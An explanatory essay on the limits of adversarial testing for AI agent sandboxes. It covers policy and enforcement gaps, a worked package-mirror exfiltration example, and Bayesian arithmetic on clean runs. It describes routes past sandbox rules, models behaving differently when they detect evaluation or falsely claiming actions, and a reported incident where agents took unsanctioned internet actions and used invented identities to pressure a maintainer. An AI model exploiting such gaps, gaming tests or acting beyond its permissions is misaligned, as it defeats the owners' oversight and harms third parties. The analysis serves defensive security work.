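# Why a clean adversarial test does not show that a sandbox matches its intended security policy

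## Sandbox policies and what an adversarial test reports

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do to the computer it runs on and to anything that computer can reach. This is the meaning in systems security, as *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains, where the aim is to limit what code that nobody trusts may do and which resources it can reach. In AI research, the word can also mean a simulator or a supervised trial, which are different subjects.

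Web browsers have long run the code of web pages in sandboxes. More recently, sandboxes have been used for AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other programs. According to *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining such agents under Linux, coding agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed, including shell commands generated by the model and scripts from package registries. A person who had to approve each command would lose much of the benefit of an agent. With a sandbox, the owner sets the limits once and the operating system enforces them on every command.

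The owner sets those limits in a policy, a set of rules on which files, hosts and commands the agent may use. Some owners have testers attack the sandbox and report the results before relying on it. Judging the report as evidence requires distinguishing between the policy the owner has in mind, the rules in the configuration and the behaviour of the running system.

### What a sandbox restricts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives examples of the limits an agent should run under: a partial view of the file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables (settings a program inherits from the program that started it), and only explicitly granted credentials.

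Sandbox policies differ widely in the file access they allow. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sandboxed shell commands can by default write only inside the working directory, but they can read nearly the whole computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, that includes cloud credentials and SSH keys (keys for logging in to other machines) unless the owner adds them to a deny list. The design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) is far stricter. The agent has no direct access even to its own workspace, and a separate program, called a broker, handles and records every read and write. Direct reads would be faster, but the policy would then miss reads of sensitive files, which it has to cover.

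The simplest network policy is to block all access. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps network access off in its default mode for local work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes finer controls for cloud tasks. The owner can list the domains the agent may contact and can also restrict it to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally request information from a server. Codex then blocks methods such as POST and PUT, which normally send data. Claude Code's built-in filter allows or blocks traffic by hostname and does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that any approach that allows outbound traffic can leak data the agent can read.

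Process limits determine which other programs the agent may start, which running programs it may interfere with and which user account it runs under. Without them, an agent might escape its other limits by launching a second program. *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures how coding agents perform under such restrictions, runs the agent as an ordinary user who cannot regain administrator rights. In that setup, every child process inherits the same restrictions.

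*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes why an owner cannot simply withhold credentials (passwords, API keys and access tokens) from an agent. Even to fix a failing test, an agent needs a key to call its model and often a GitHub token, and an agent that can read a token can also send it elsewhere. The network connection that brings in packages can carry data out, and the finished code change may alter the scripts that run automatically on the next push. An agent could not do its job in a sandbox with no openings, so every practical policy allows some, and the owner has to choose them.

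### Intended policy, written policy and enforced behaviour

The intended policy is what the owner wants the sandbox to let the confined program do and what the owner wants it to prevent, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written policy is the rules and settings the owner gives the sandbox, such as which files, hosts and commands are allowed. Enforced behaviour is what the running sandbox actually allows.

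These distinctions predate AI agents. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) uses a four-level hierarchy due to Carlson to study the insider threat, the danger from people who already have legitimate access. The top level is an imaginary oracle that knows, for any person, object, action and purpose, whether the action is acceptable. The second is the feasible policy, which contains only what a computer system can express. The third is the configured policy that an administrator has actually set, and the fourth is whatever is possible on the machine, including through bugs. For example, Yasmin may read medical records in order to treat patients. A computer works with accounts and actions, not people and purposes, so the rule on the machine is only that the account "yasmin" may read medical records. If Yasmin reads a record to sell it to an insurer, she complies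 with the machine's rule but breaks the rule that she may read records to treat patients.

The oracle layer corresponds to the intended policy, the configured policy to the written policy, and the bottom layer to enforced behaviour. The feasible layer needs no separate term because its effect appears as a difference between the intended and written policies.

*Provably Secure Networks* (2017), a thesis on network configuration, separates requirements, policy and mechanism in much the same way. It attributes security problems to mismatches between them, where a policy fails to reflect a requirement or a mechanism fails to implement the policy.

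The first sort of mismatch is a policy gap, which is behaviour that the written policy permits but the intended policy forbids. Suppose a hospital wants only the assigned nurse to open a patient's record, but the rule in the system requires only that the user be a nurse. Every nurse can then open the record, even though the system works as configured. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists this case among the recurring errors that language models make when translating policies into code. Such a rule compiles without errors. People make similar errors by neglect, such as when nobody promptly removes the privileges of an employee who has left the company, an example Bishop and colleagues mention.

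An enforcement gap is behaviour that the written policy forbids but the running sandbox allows. Suppose the hospital's rule correctly limits access to the assigned nurse, but a fault in the search page shows the record to all nurses. The software needs fixing, but the rule can stay as it is. Every action that the sandbox allows against the owner's wishes falls into one of the two gaps, because the written policy either permits it or forbids it.

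Whether a gap is in the policy or its enforcement can depend on what counts as the policy. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for experiments on machine-checked software, ran its agents under settings that denied reading on a list of paths. The operating system enforced the denial for the shell tool and anything that tool started, but the agent's own file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, and no permission rule covered it. This was an enforcement gap if the policy was the list of forbidden paths, but a policy gap if the policy was the complete settings, which lacked a rule for the file tool. Either way, the agent could read forbidden files. When the experimenters planted a marker in one, it appeared in the agent's final message until they added rules for the file tool.

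Research on agents has concentrated on enforcement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and finds that the access-control and enforcement work all assumes a correctly specified policy. None of it studies policies that are too permissive by mistake. The survey also covers ShellSieve, a tool that used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 denylists (lists of forbidden commands) from GitHub, then ran the proposals to confirm that they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. Rashidi infers that policy authors' errors are plausibly at least as large a source of risk as enforcement failures. This is a conjecture, but the denylist figures make it reasonable.

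### Adversarial tests and specification checks

In an adversarial test, an attacker tries to make the confined program do something forbidden. The attacker may be a security firm, a model told to find a way out, or a script that replays a fixed list of hostile commands. The attacker has a specific goal, such as reading a certain file or getting a message to an outside server, and a budget that limits the attempts, the hours or the money. After each attempt, a scorer, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the result counts as a violation. The report gives the tally, ideally with a description of the set-up.

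The goal and the scorer determine much of what an adversarial test can find. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, had a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, during a common use of the agent. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, did not qualify if they crossed no security boundary, and neither did exploits that required the agent to run in an unsafe or permission-less mode. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The prizes were for finding flaws in the products, not overly permissive customer configurations.

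How the scorer defines an escape can also change the headline figure several times over. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) replayed 94 commands that should have been refused, and 66 of them produced a result that could be evaluated at the sandbox. The shell or tool layer refused 57, an approval step refused 4, and 5 ran with some effect, a rate of 7.6%. Three of the five had deleted files inside the workspace, and the agent's own scratch files contaminated the result of a fourth. The fifth had silently deleted a decoy file outside the workspace and returned a success code. Counting only that one as an escape gives a rate of 1.5%. It succeeded because of an enforcement gap. The sandbox blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletions only on the workspace's own disk volume, and the decoy was on another. If the decoy had been on the same volume, the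 sandbox would have refused that deletion too, and the test would have found no escape.

A clean run is an adversarial test in which the scorer recorded no violation. Rashidi cites such a result for the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Under a strict policy, the attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, on the assumption that nobody had compromised the enforcement framework.

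An owner can also learn about a system by reading its rules. Bishop and Peisert's *Your Security Policy is What??* describes an auditor checking that no machine at a site accepts telnet, an old protocol for remote login. The hosts she tries refuse connections on telnet's usual port, so she concludes that the site complies. But many hosts' configuration files contain a line that starts the telnet service at the next reboot, and she would have seen this violation if she had read them.

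A specification check determines whether the written policy permits any modelled request that the stated intended policy forbids. It examines the rules without running the sandbox, and aims either to prove that no such request exists or to return one as a witness. In *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, the user supplies a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. The engine then tries either to prove that no sequence of actions leads to the bad state or, within a search budget, to find one that does.

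### A coding agent and a package mirror

A company runs a coding agent in a sandbox. Under the intended policy, the agent may read and write its work folder and download packages (bundles of ready-made code) from one internal mirror, a server where the company keeps copies of public packages. The agent must not send data out of the sandbox, even to the mirror, because the many people and programs that use the mirror could fetch it.

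The written policy permits reading and writing in the work folder. It also permits any traffic to the mirror on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and denies traffic to all other hosts. Since the network rule specifies only a host and a port, it permits uploads as well as downloads.

| Action by the agent | Intended policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the work folder | permits | permits |
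| Download a package from the mirror | permits | permits |
| Upload a file to the mirror | forbids | permits |
| Connect to any other host | forbids | forbids |

The third row is a policy gap, and using it takes no skill. OpenAI's documentation on internet access gives an example of a single line of shell code that posts the text of the latest commit to an outside website. A similar line addressed to the mirror would comply with this company's rule. The HTTP method restriction that OpenAI offers for Codex would have blocked a POST upload, but the company's rule does not include one.

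The company now brings in a red team, people or models used to attack a system. The team makes 500 attempts to get the agent to do something forbidden, and its report lists no violation. Suppose the report is honest and the count is right. The owner must use this report and the written policy to decide whether to let the agent work on the company's private code. Can the owner conclude from the report that the sandbox does what the company intended?

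## Why a clean run leaves the policy unexamined

The owner cannot conclude from the report that the sandbox matches the company's intended policy, because the report only records attempts and does not assess the rules. The company wants no uploads, but its network rule permits uploads to the mirror, and 500 attempts without a recorded violation do not change that.

The written policy matches the intended policy if the intended policy permits everything that the written policy permits. Write W(a) for "the written policy permits action a" and I(a) for "the intended policy permits action a". A match is then the claim that, for every action a, if W(a) is true, I(a) is true as well. A policy gap is an action for which W(a) is true and I(a) is false, such as the upload. (A written policy can also be too strict and block work that the owner wants done. A match in this sense does not rule that out.)

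A clean run shows only that the scorer did not count the outcome of any attempt from a₁ to a₅₀₀ as a violation. This result covers 500 actions at the time someone tried them, whereas a match covers every action the agent could take, including those nobody has thought of. The result also refers to neither W nor I, so the attempts are evidence about the two policies only if they reached the rules and the scorer judged them as the owner would.

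Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety guarantees by how much they cover. Red teaming gives an "empirical" guarantee, which covers a finite set of tested inputs, while a "universal" guarantee covers every action the agent can express. They obtained a universal guarantee for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their method treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and proves that the software around it never carries out an action that breaks the policy. But they list the policy among the things a user still has to trust. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) sets out conformance rules for high-risk actions by AI agents. A system can meet all of these rules even if its root policy, the top-level policy that operational rules may not override, is wrong. Since a policy can be wrong even when its enforcement is proven, 500 failed attacks on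 the enforcement do not show that the policy is right.

### Five clean runs with the gap in place

The red team's report could have arisen in at least five ways. In all of them, the same rule was in force and the agent could make the upload throughout.

The team may never have tried an upload, and instead spent its attempts on other hosts, files outside the work folder and bugs in the sandbox software. This is probably the most common case, because people hired to break a sandbox look for ways past what it blocks and don't see sending a file to a permitted host as an achievement. The Pwn2Own contest also had no prize for such an upload.

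Perhaps a tester did try the upload, but while the mirror was down. The command timed out, no file left the sandbox, and the scorer correctly recorded no violation. A full disk on the mirror or an expired certificate would have had the same effect. No rule stopped the upload, but the tally counts it the same way as an attempt that the sandbox blocked. Testers can distinguish the two if they record why each attempt failed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* excludes commands that could not be evaluated at the sandbox from its escape rate. A red team that counts every failed command as a success for the sandbox has no reason to repeat the upload the next day. A positive control, which is a weakness planted on purpose, can show whether the test set-up was working.

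The upload may also have been no help in reaching the team's goal. Suppose the company asked the team to read a signing key stored outside the work folder. The file rules decide whether that succeeds, and an attacker who notices that the mirror accepts uploads gains nothing by using one. The clean result for the Open Agent Passport has the same limit. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the contest behind it, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. No attempt succeeded under the strict policy, which gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, although in several sessions participants had convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. This is good evidence that the policy engine blocked unauthorized transfers even when the model had been persuaded. But the goal was a transfer, so the result is no evidence about anything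 else the agent could have done, such as revealing account details.

In the contest, the model gave in to the attack but the policy held. In the mirror example, the attack can instead fail at the model. The red team asks the agent to upload a file, and the model refuses or falsely claims to have uploaded it. No request reaches the network rule, so the result is evidence only of how one model responded to one prompt. The company may replace that model next month without changing the policy.

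Whether a model refuses may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 detected evaluations better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.819 for humans. The paper argues that if a model detects a test and adapts to it, its compliance in the test is an optimistic upper bound on its compliance in use. A test's surroundings can reveal it, as can the task itself. To separate the two, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code and reran them in an evaluation set-up. A red team that fills the work folder with dummy files for an invented company risks revealing the test through its surroundings.

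It is less clear how far models act on such suspicions. Nayan and colleagues found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it vary independently across models. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, compared episodes where the model's visible reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation with episodes where it did not. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes that mentioned one were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also had lower unsafe rates when they mentioned a possible evaluation. *SayDo* nevertheless concludes that suspicion does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then poured the liquid as instructed. The comparison also cannot show whether suspicion causes caution, since an obviously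 dangerous task might prompt both. Sandbox testers can avoid this question by using a script that issues the upload command directly, so that the test does not depend on the model's willingness.

Finally, the agent may have uploaded the file to the mirror, which stored it where anyone with access could fetch it. In that case, the scorer recorded no violation because it checked the network rule, which permits traffic to the mirror on port 443.

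### A scorer that uses the written policy

More testing can overcome most of these failures. A team can try a wider range of actions, repeat the ones that timed out, test other goals, or replace the model with a script, and one of its attempts may eventually be an upload that succeeds and gets counted. But more testing doesn't help if the scorer judges by the written policy. Such a scorer records a violation only when W(a) is false, and a policy gap is by definition an action for which W(a) is true. The scorer would therefore record no violations however many times the agent uploaded the company's entire code base.

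Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a null result carries no evidence if the procedure would produce it equally often whether the system is safe or unsafe. A scorer that uses the written policy is equally likely to report a clean run whether or not that policy has gaps, so a clean run is not evidence that the policy is right. The scorer can still detect enforcement gaps, so a clean run may be decent evidence that the sandbox follows its rules.

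*KedgeFlow* (2026), a paper on a control system for enterprise agents, describes an experiment with a request that such a scorer would pass. A scripted agent asked to drain a machine, which means moving its work elsewhere so that it can go out of service. The experimenters had classed this action as undesirable beforehand and deliberately set a permissive policy. The request obtained authorization and a signed grant, passed every later check, and took effect. The authorization records would show a valid request from start to finish. Only the experimenters' label, which came from outside the policy, marked the outcome as bad. The paper concludes that its enforcement method "cannot repair a policy that authorizes the wrong action". This was a single scripted case against a mock target, so it illustrates the logic but does not show how often real policies go wrong.

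A tester can easily build a scorer of this kind by accident. A program can already read the written policy, while the intended policy may exist only in the owner's head, so a tester who needs an automatic judge will use the configuration file. Separate scoring rules do not help if they come from the same misreading of the owner's wishes. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes the policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation, and it sees no other text, so that an attacker cannot influence the policy. *Sapien* acknowledges that enforcement is meaningful only if the policy reflects what the user intended, and it relies on the model to translate that intent accurately. If a tester had the same model write the scoring rules from the same request, the policy and the rules could easily contain the same misreading.

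A scorer may also fail because it does not monitor the action. *AgentTriage* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing security failures in agents, judges each run by rules that are fixed in advance and that the attacker cannot change. It notes that its integrity checks cannot reveal events outside the part of the system they monitor. If the company's scorer monitored only the work folder, it would miss an upload for this reason, and monitoring the network would fix that. More monitoring would not fix a scorer with the wrong rule, because it would approve every upload it detected. Fixing that scorer requires a statement of the intended policy written independently of the configuration. In the mirror example, it would be enough to state that the agent sends no data out of the sandbox, including to the mirror, which would make the first upload a violation.

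### One counterexample and any number of clean attempts

The claim that the written policy matches the intended one covers every action, so a single counterexample refutes it. Suppose one of a tester's 500 attempts uploads a file. The upload is a counterexample if the owner confirms that the file arrived, that the written policy permits the transfer and that the intended policy forbids it. If the written policy also forbids the transfer, the tester has found an enforcement gap, and the two policies may still match. A confirmed counterexample refutes the claim even if the other 499 attempts were clean. If all 500 attempts are clean, they may raise the owner's confidence, by an amount that depends on probabilities, but they do not prove the claim, because an action that nobody tried could still be a counterexample.

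Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the best-known statement of this asymmetry. He wrote that testing can be used to show that a program has bugs, "but never to show their absence". The remark followed from a calculation about hardware. His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit accepts 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds per multiplication. A tester can therefore only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that such a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. The owner of a sandbox can readily follow this advice, because the written policy is short and anyone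 in the company can read it.

The word "never" is too strong when there are few inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if there are finitely many. The same holds for a policy. Suppose the company installs a filter that distinguishes three hosts and nine HTTP methods and drops all other traffic, which leaves the agent 27 kinds of request. If a tester sends one of each, and someone who knows the intended policy judges the filter's decisions, a clean result proves that the filter matches the policy for those 27 kinds. The scorer has to judge the decisions rather than whether the requests succeed, since an outage at the mirror would otherwise spoil this test too.

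The proof holds only if the list separates the requests the intended policy allows from those it forbids. Even a GET request can carry data out, because the agent can write the data into the address it asks for, and the intended policy forbids that too. The list may therefore treat two GET requests to the mirror as the same when only one of them leaks data. Listing every possible address would make exhaustive testing impractical again, as in Dijkstra's 10,000-year example. The list also grows quickly if the policy takes earlier events into account. *Sapien* can make its answer depend on what the agent has already seen, for instance by allowing a payment only if it matches an earlier transaction record. Testing such a policy exhaustively means testing sequences of requests, and 27 kinds of request form 14,348,907 different sequences of five.

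### Penetrate and patch

People in computer security made a similar argument at about the same time. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. It tested whether a machine was safe enough by using tiger teams, groups that logged in as ordinary users and tried to get at information they weren't allowed to see.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel questioned the value of tiger teams because their results depended so heavily on who was in them. If a team found flaws and the manufacturer corrected them, nobody could be sure that it had found them all. If it found none, people could say only that the system's security was unknown. This second case was still hypothetical, because no known tiger team had yet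 failed to find flaws. The panel traced much of the trouble to the lack of a model, a precise statement of what the system was supposed to protect. Without one, evaluators had no criteria for accepting or rejecting the finished product, just as a scorer has none without an intended policy to judge by.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed that study, had served on tiger teams himself. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described a "penetrate and patch treadmill". His team broke into Multics, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and Honeywell produced a new version that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported. The team then broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Schell considered the Air Force lucky that its computers were so easy to penetrate. He thought the greater danger would come when a tiger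 team failed and people found it plausible to call the computer secure as a result. A company with a report of 500 clean attempts faces that danger.

### Would a strong attacker have found the gap?

A red team's skill at breaking operating systems does not guarantee that the test will expose an open upload. The team would have to know what the owner meant to forbid and search the actions that the sandbox permits as thoroughly as the barriers. The upload would also have to work during the test, and the scorer would have to judge it by the owner's wishes.

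Strong attackers do sometimes find policy gaps. On an IBM computer that held confidential procurement data, Schell's team asked for the password file by name, and the computer printed every user's password. The designers had not thought of permission to print files as a security matter. The team could tell this was a gap because every tiger team knows that passwords are secret. By contrast, uploading to an internal server is ordinary work at many companies, and an outsider has no way to tell that this company forbids it. The participants in the banking contest also could not see the policy they were attacking. According to *Before the Tool Call*, they were self-selected and leaned towards persuasion over technical attacks, so the result may not hold for well-resourced professional groups.

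The record of tiger teams is also evidence that one good team does not find every hole. In Schell's experience, new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and junior staff with no special training succeeded once they were given the task.

The company could make the objection much stronger by giving the red team both policies. A competent tester who read "no data leaves the sandbox" beside "any traffic to the mirror on port 443" would probably spot the upload within minutes. But the tester would find it by comparing the two texts, which is a manual specification check and requires none of the 500 attempts.

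### Is a gap harmless if nobody uses it?

The other objection is that the gap exists but may not matter, because 500 hostile attempts did not use it and months of ordinary work have brought no complaint. That would follow if the owner could be sure of noticing any use of the gap, and if future agents, tasks and attackers resembled past ones.

The upload is hard to notice because it complies with the written policy. An alarm for denied requests won't go off, and the mirror's log will show one more connection from a machine that connects to it all day. Schell's teams found that even real break-ins left little evidence. The IBM computer printed its passwords without recording that it had. Multics logged the team's unauthorized access, but the team edited the log. The team also hid a trap door, a few instructions that bypass the security checks, in the manufacturer's master copy of the system.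 The manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it was there and how it worked.

Schell's historical parallel was the Enigma cipher machine, which the Germans considered completely safe although the British had solved it before the war was properly under way. Only direct evidence from their own counterintelligence would have convinced the Germans that it was broken, and that came after they had lost. Schell concluded that the absence of a demonstrated compromise is "absolutely not a demonstration of security". He was writing about states with strong reasons to hide their success, and most companies face less patient opponents, but his point about evidence applies to any gap whose use looks like normal traffic.

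An agent's past behavior also doesn't settle what it will do next. Dijkstra observed that his multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but that its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Even if an agent isn't hostile and no attacker is involved, one that has never uploaded anything may start when the company switches to a new model, or when a task involves sharing a large file and the mirror is the only server it can reach.

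Some gaps are harmless. If the mirror immediately deleted every uploaded file and kept no copy, the owner might decide that uploads to it were acceptable. That decision would change the intended policy to match the written one on this point. But the owner can make it only if they know that the rule permits uploads, and the red team's report does not mention uploads.

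## Working out how much a clean run is worth

Suppose the owner has not noticed that the network rule permits uploads, and has only the report of 500 clean attempts as evidence. The report should make the owner somewhat less worried about gaps. How much less depends on how likely the team was to return the same report if a gap existed.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability of getting one if a gap exists, divided by the probability of getting one if no gap exists:

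L = P(clean run | gap) ÷ P(clean run | no gap)

The owner multiplies the odds that a gap exists by L to get the new odds. If L is 1, the odds stay the same. The closer L is to 0, the stronger the evidence that there is no gap.

Suppose an agent in a sandbox can make 10,000 different requests, and a gap, if there is one, consists of exactly one of them. A tester tries 500 distinct requests at random, and the scorer makes no mistakes. If there is a gap, the tester has a 5% chance of finding it, so the run comes out clean 95% of the time. Without a gap it always comes out clean, so L is 0.95. An owner who began with even odds that a gap exists now has odds of 0.95 to 1, a probability of 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49%. To bring that probability down to 5%, the tester would need clean results on 9,474 of the 10,000 requests.

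The final estimate also depends on the owner's estimate before the test. An owner who began at 10% ends at 9.5%, and one who began at 90% ends at 89.5%, so two people who disagreed about the sandbox before this test will disagree almost as much after it.

Larger gaps are much easier to find. If 100 of the 10,000 requests use the gap, 500 random attempts miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time, and a clean run lowers a 50% prior probability that the gap exists to about 0.6%. The upload gap is large because sending any file to the mirror uses it, so a tester who picked requests at random would probably find it quickly. But red teams choose the requests they think are worth trying, so they can be much better than random testing at finding some gaps and much worse at finding others.

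### Zero harms in n prompts

Kaur works out the ratio for a common kind of safety test, in which testers send a model a fixed set of hostile prompts and count the harmful responses. The two hypotheses are an elevated harm rate, p₁, and an acceptable one, p₀. If the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the ratio for a clean result is

L = ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ

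Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean run lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. At that rate, 520 prompts produce about half a harmful response on average, and 59% of such tests produce none.

The same arithmetic gives the risk of false certification, which is the probability that a system with a given harm rate passes with no failures. To keep that risk below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

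Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these figures. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none meets the 5% standard for harms that occur once in a thousand prompts. Comparing two models is harder. If one model's harm rate is 1% and the other's is 0.5%, a suite has a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, depending on its size. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. The audit tests only the size of each suite, at harm rates that Kaur assumed, and the suites measure different things. One counts refusals of harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore does not rank them by quality.

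An owner needs stronger evidence from a clean result when wrongly trusting the system would be much worse than delaying it unnecessarily. Under Kaur's rule, an owner who starts at even odds and considers the first mistake 100 times as bad as the second should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

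For the mirror company, 500 clean attempts would put a 95% upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of violations, if the attempts were independent. But the limit applies only to requests like those the team sent. As Kaur points out, clean results on one mix of prompts, however many there are, don't limit the harm rate on another mix unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

### A clean sheet against a single failure

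It may seem obvious that one failure counts for more than any number of passes. Kaur shows that for harm rates this is not always so. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the elevated one, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean sheet if the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence above that. At 1% against 0.5%, the clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence. (Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.)

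When the two harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer model, because the expected number of harmful responses is about five at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. A clean run and a single failure favour different models only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. At 0.2% against 0.1%, Kaur's formulas give a ratio of 0.59 for a clean run and 1.19 for one failure. The clean run is the stronger evidence in that case, but neither result is strong.

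Both of Kaur's hypothetical models sometimes produce harm, whereas a single counterexample shows that a sandbox has a policy gap, unless the tester has made a mistake. Kaur does a similar calculation for whether a model can produce some output at all. If the checking procedure wrongly confirms a finding with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%.

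### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

Kaur argues that the value of a clean run depends on how much more often the test finds a violation in an unsafe system than in a safe one, rather than on the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) that testers often advertise. Let q₁ be the chance that one campaign finds a violation if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is safe. A series of n independent clean campaigns is then ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe.

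Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One clean campaign then has a ratio of 0.11, and matching that evidence would take roughly 4,400 prompts like those in the benchmark. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the attacker's success rate against unsafe systems is still 0.9, but five clean campaigns together provide less evidence than one did when q₀ was 0.1. If q₀ is also 0.9, a clean campaign provides no evidence. Kaur chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them.

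In a sandbox test, q₀ is the false alarm rate. If a scorer counted deletions inside the agent's own workspace, such as those in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, as escapes, it would report violations even in a sandbox with no gap. This would inflate the attacker's measured success rate.

Testers can also overstate n. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert chooses each in light of the last. If the company's red team worked this way, its 500 attempts may count as one trial, or as ten if ten people worked separately. The overstatement is smaller when a script replays variants of a few attacks. With 25 variants of each attack and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 500 attempts to about 147. Kaur calls this correction rough, but any positive correlation makes a clean run more likely when a gap exists, and therefore weaker evidence.

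### An attacker who is blind to the gap

These formulas assume that each new trial has an independent chance of finding the gap. But if nobody on the red team regards sending a file to a permitted host as a violation, later attempts are no more likely to find the gap than the first. Kaur's paper mentions a similar limit in models. If a model recognises a test and adopts a single strategy for all of it, every response depends on that one decision, which limits what the responses can reveal together. The paper's formula has no term for attackers who overlook a type of violation. The version below extends the formula to sandboxes by adding one, and its numbers are only illustrative.

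Let s be the probability that the attacker is blind to this kind of gap, so that no attempt will ever find it. Otherwise, each attempt finds it with probability q. Then

P(clean run | gap) = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. The chance of a clean run in a sandbox with a gap therefore never falls below s, however many attempts the attacker makes. If a sandbox without a gap always gives a clean run, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below s either.

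The table shows the probability that a gap exists after a clean run, for an owner who put that probability at 50% before the run. Each attempt by an attacker who isn't blind has a 1% chance of finding the gap.

| Clean attempts | Attacker certainly not blind (s = 0) | 30% chance that the attacker is blind (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 23% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 23% |

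With s at 0.3, the owner's doubt levels off at 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. Nearly all of the improvement from 5,000 attempts comes in the first 500. An owner who needs the ratio of 0.01 from Kaur's cost rule cannot reach it with this attacker, however many attempts it makes. To reach it, the owner would have to be at least 99% sure that the attacker would recognise this kind of gap.

A second team may help more than further attempts by the first. If each team has a 30% chance of being blind, and the two chances are independent, both are blind 9% of the time and the floor drops from 23% to about 8%. But teams with similar training may well overlook the same things, and two teams that both lack the intended policy share a cause of blindness. In the extreme case, the second team is blind whenever the first is, and the floor stays at 23%.

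An owner can only estimate s, and nobody should treat 0.3 as typical. Some recent runs of AI agents give an idea of how often a dangerous permission can go unused and how much that depends on the agent.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting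 harm.

No agent broke out of the sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes AISI's technical report, which says the internet access was deliberate and "not due to sandbox escape". According to AISI, staff gave agents access so they could download tools, and did not anticipate that an agent would use it against real people. The staff had not specifically told the agents not to do so. As with the package mirror, a connection opened for downloads also allowed actions that the owner did not want.

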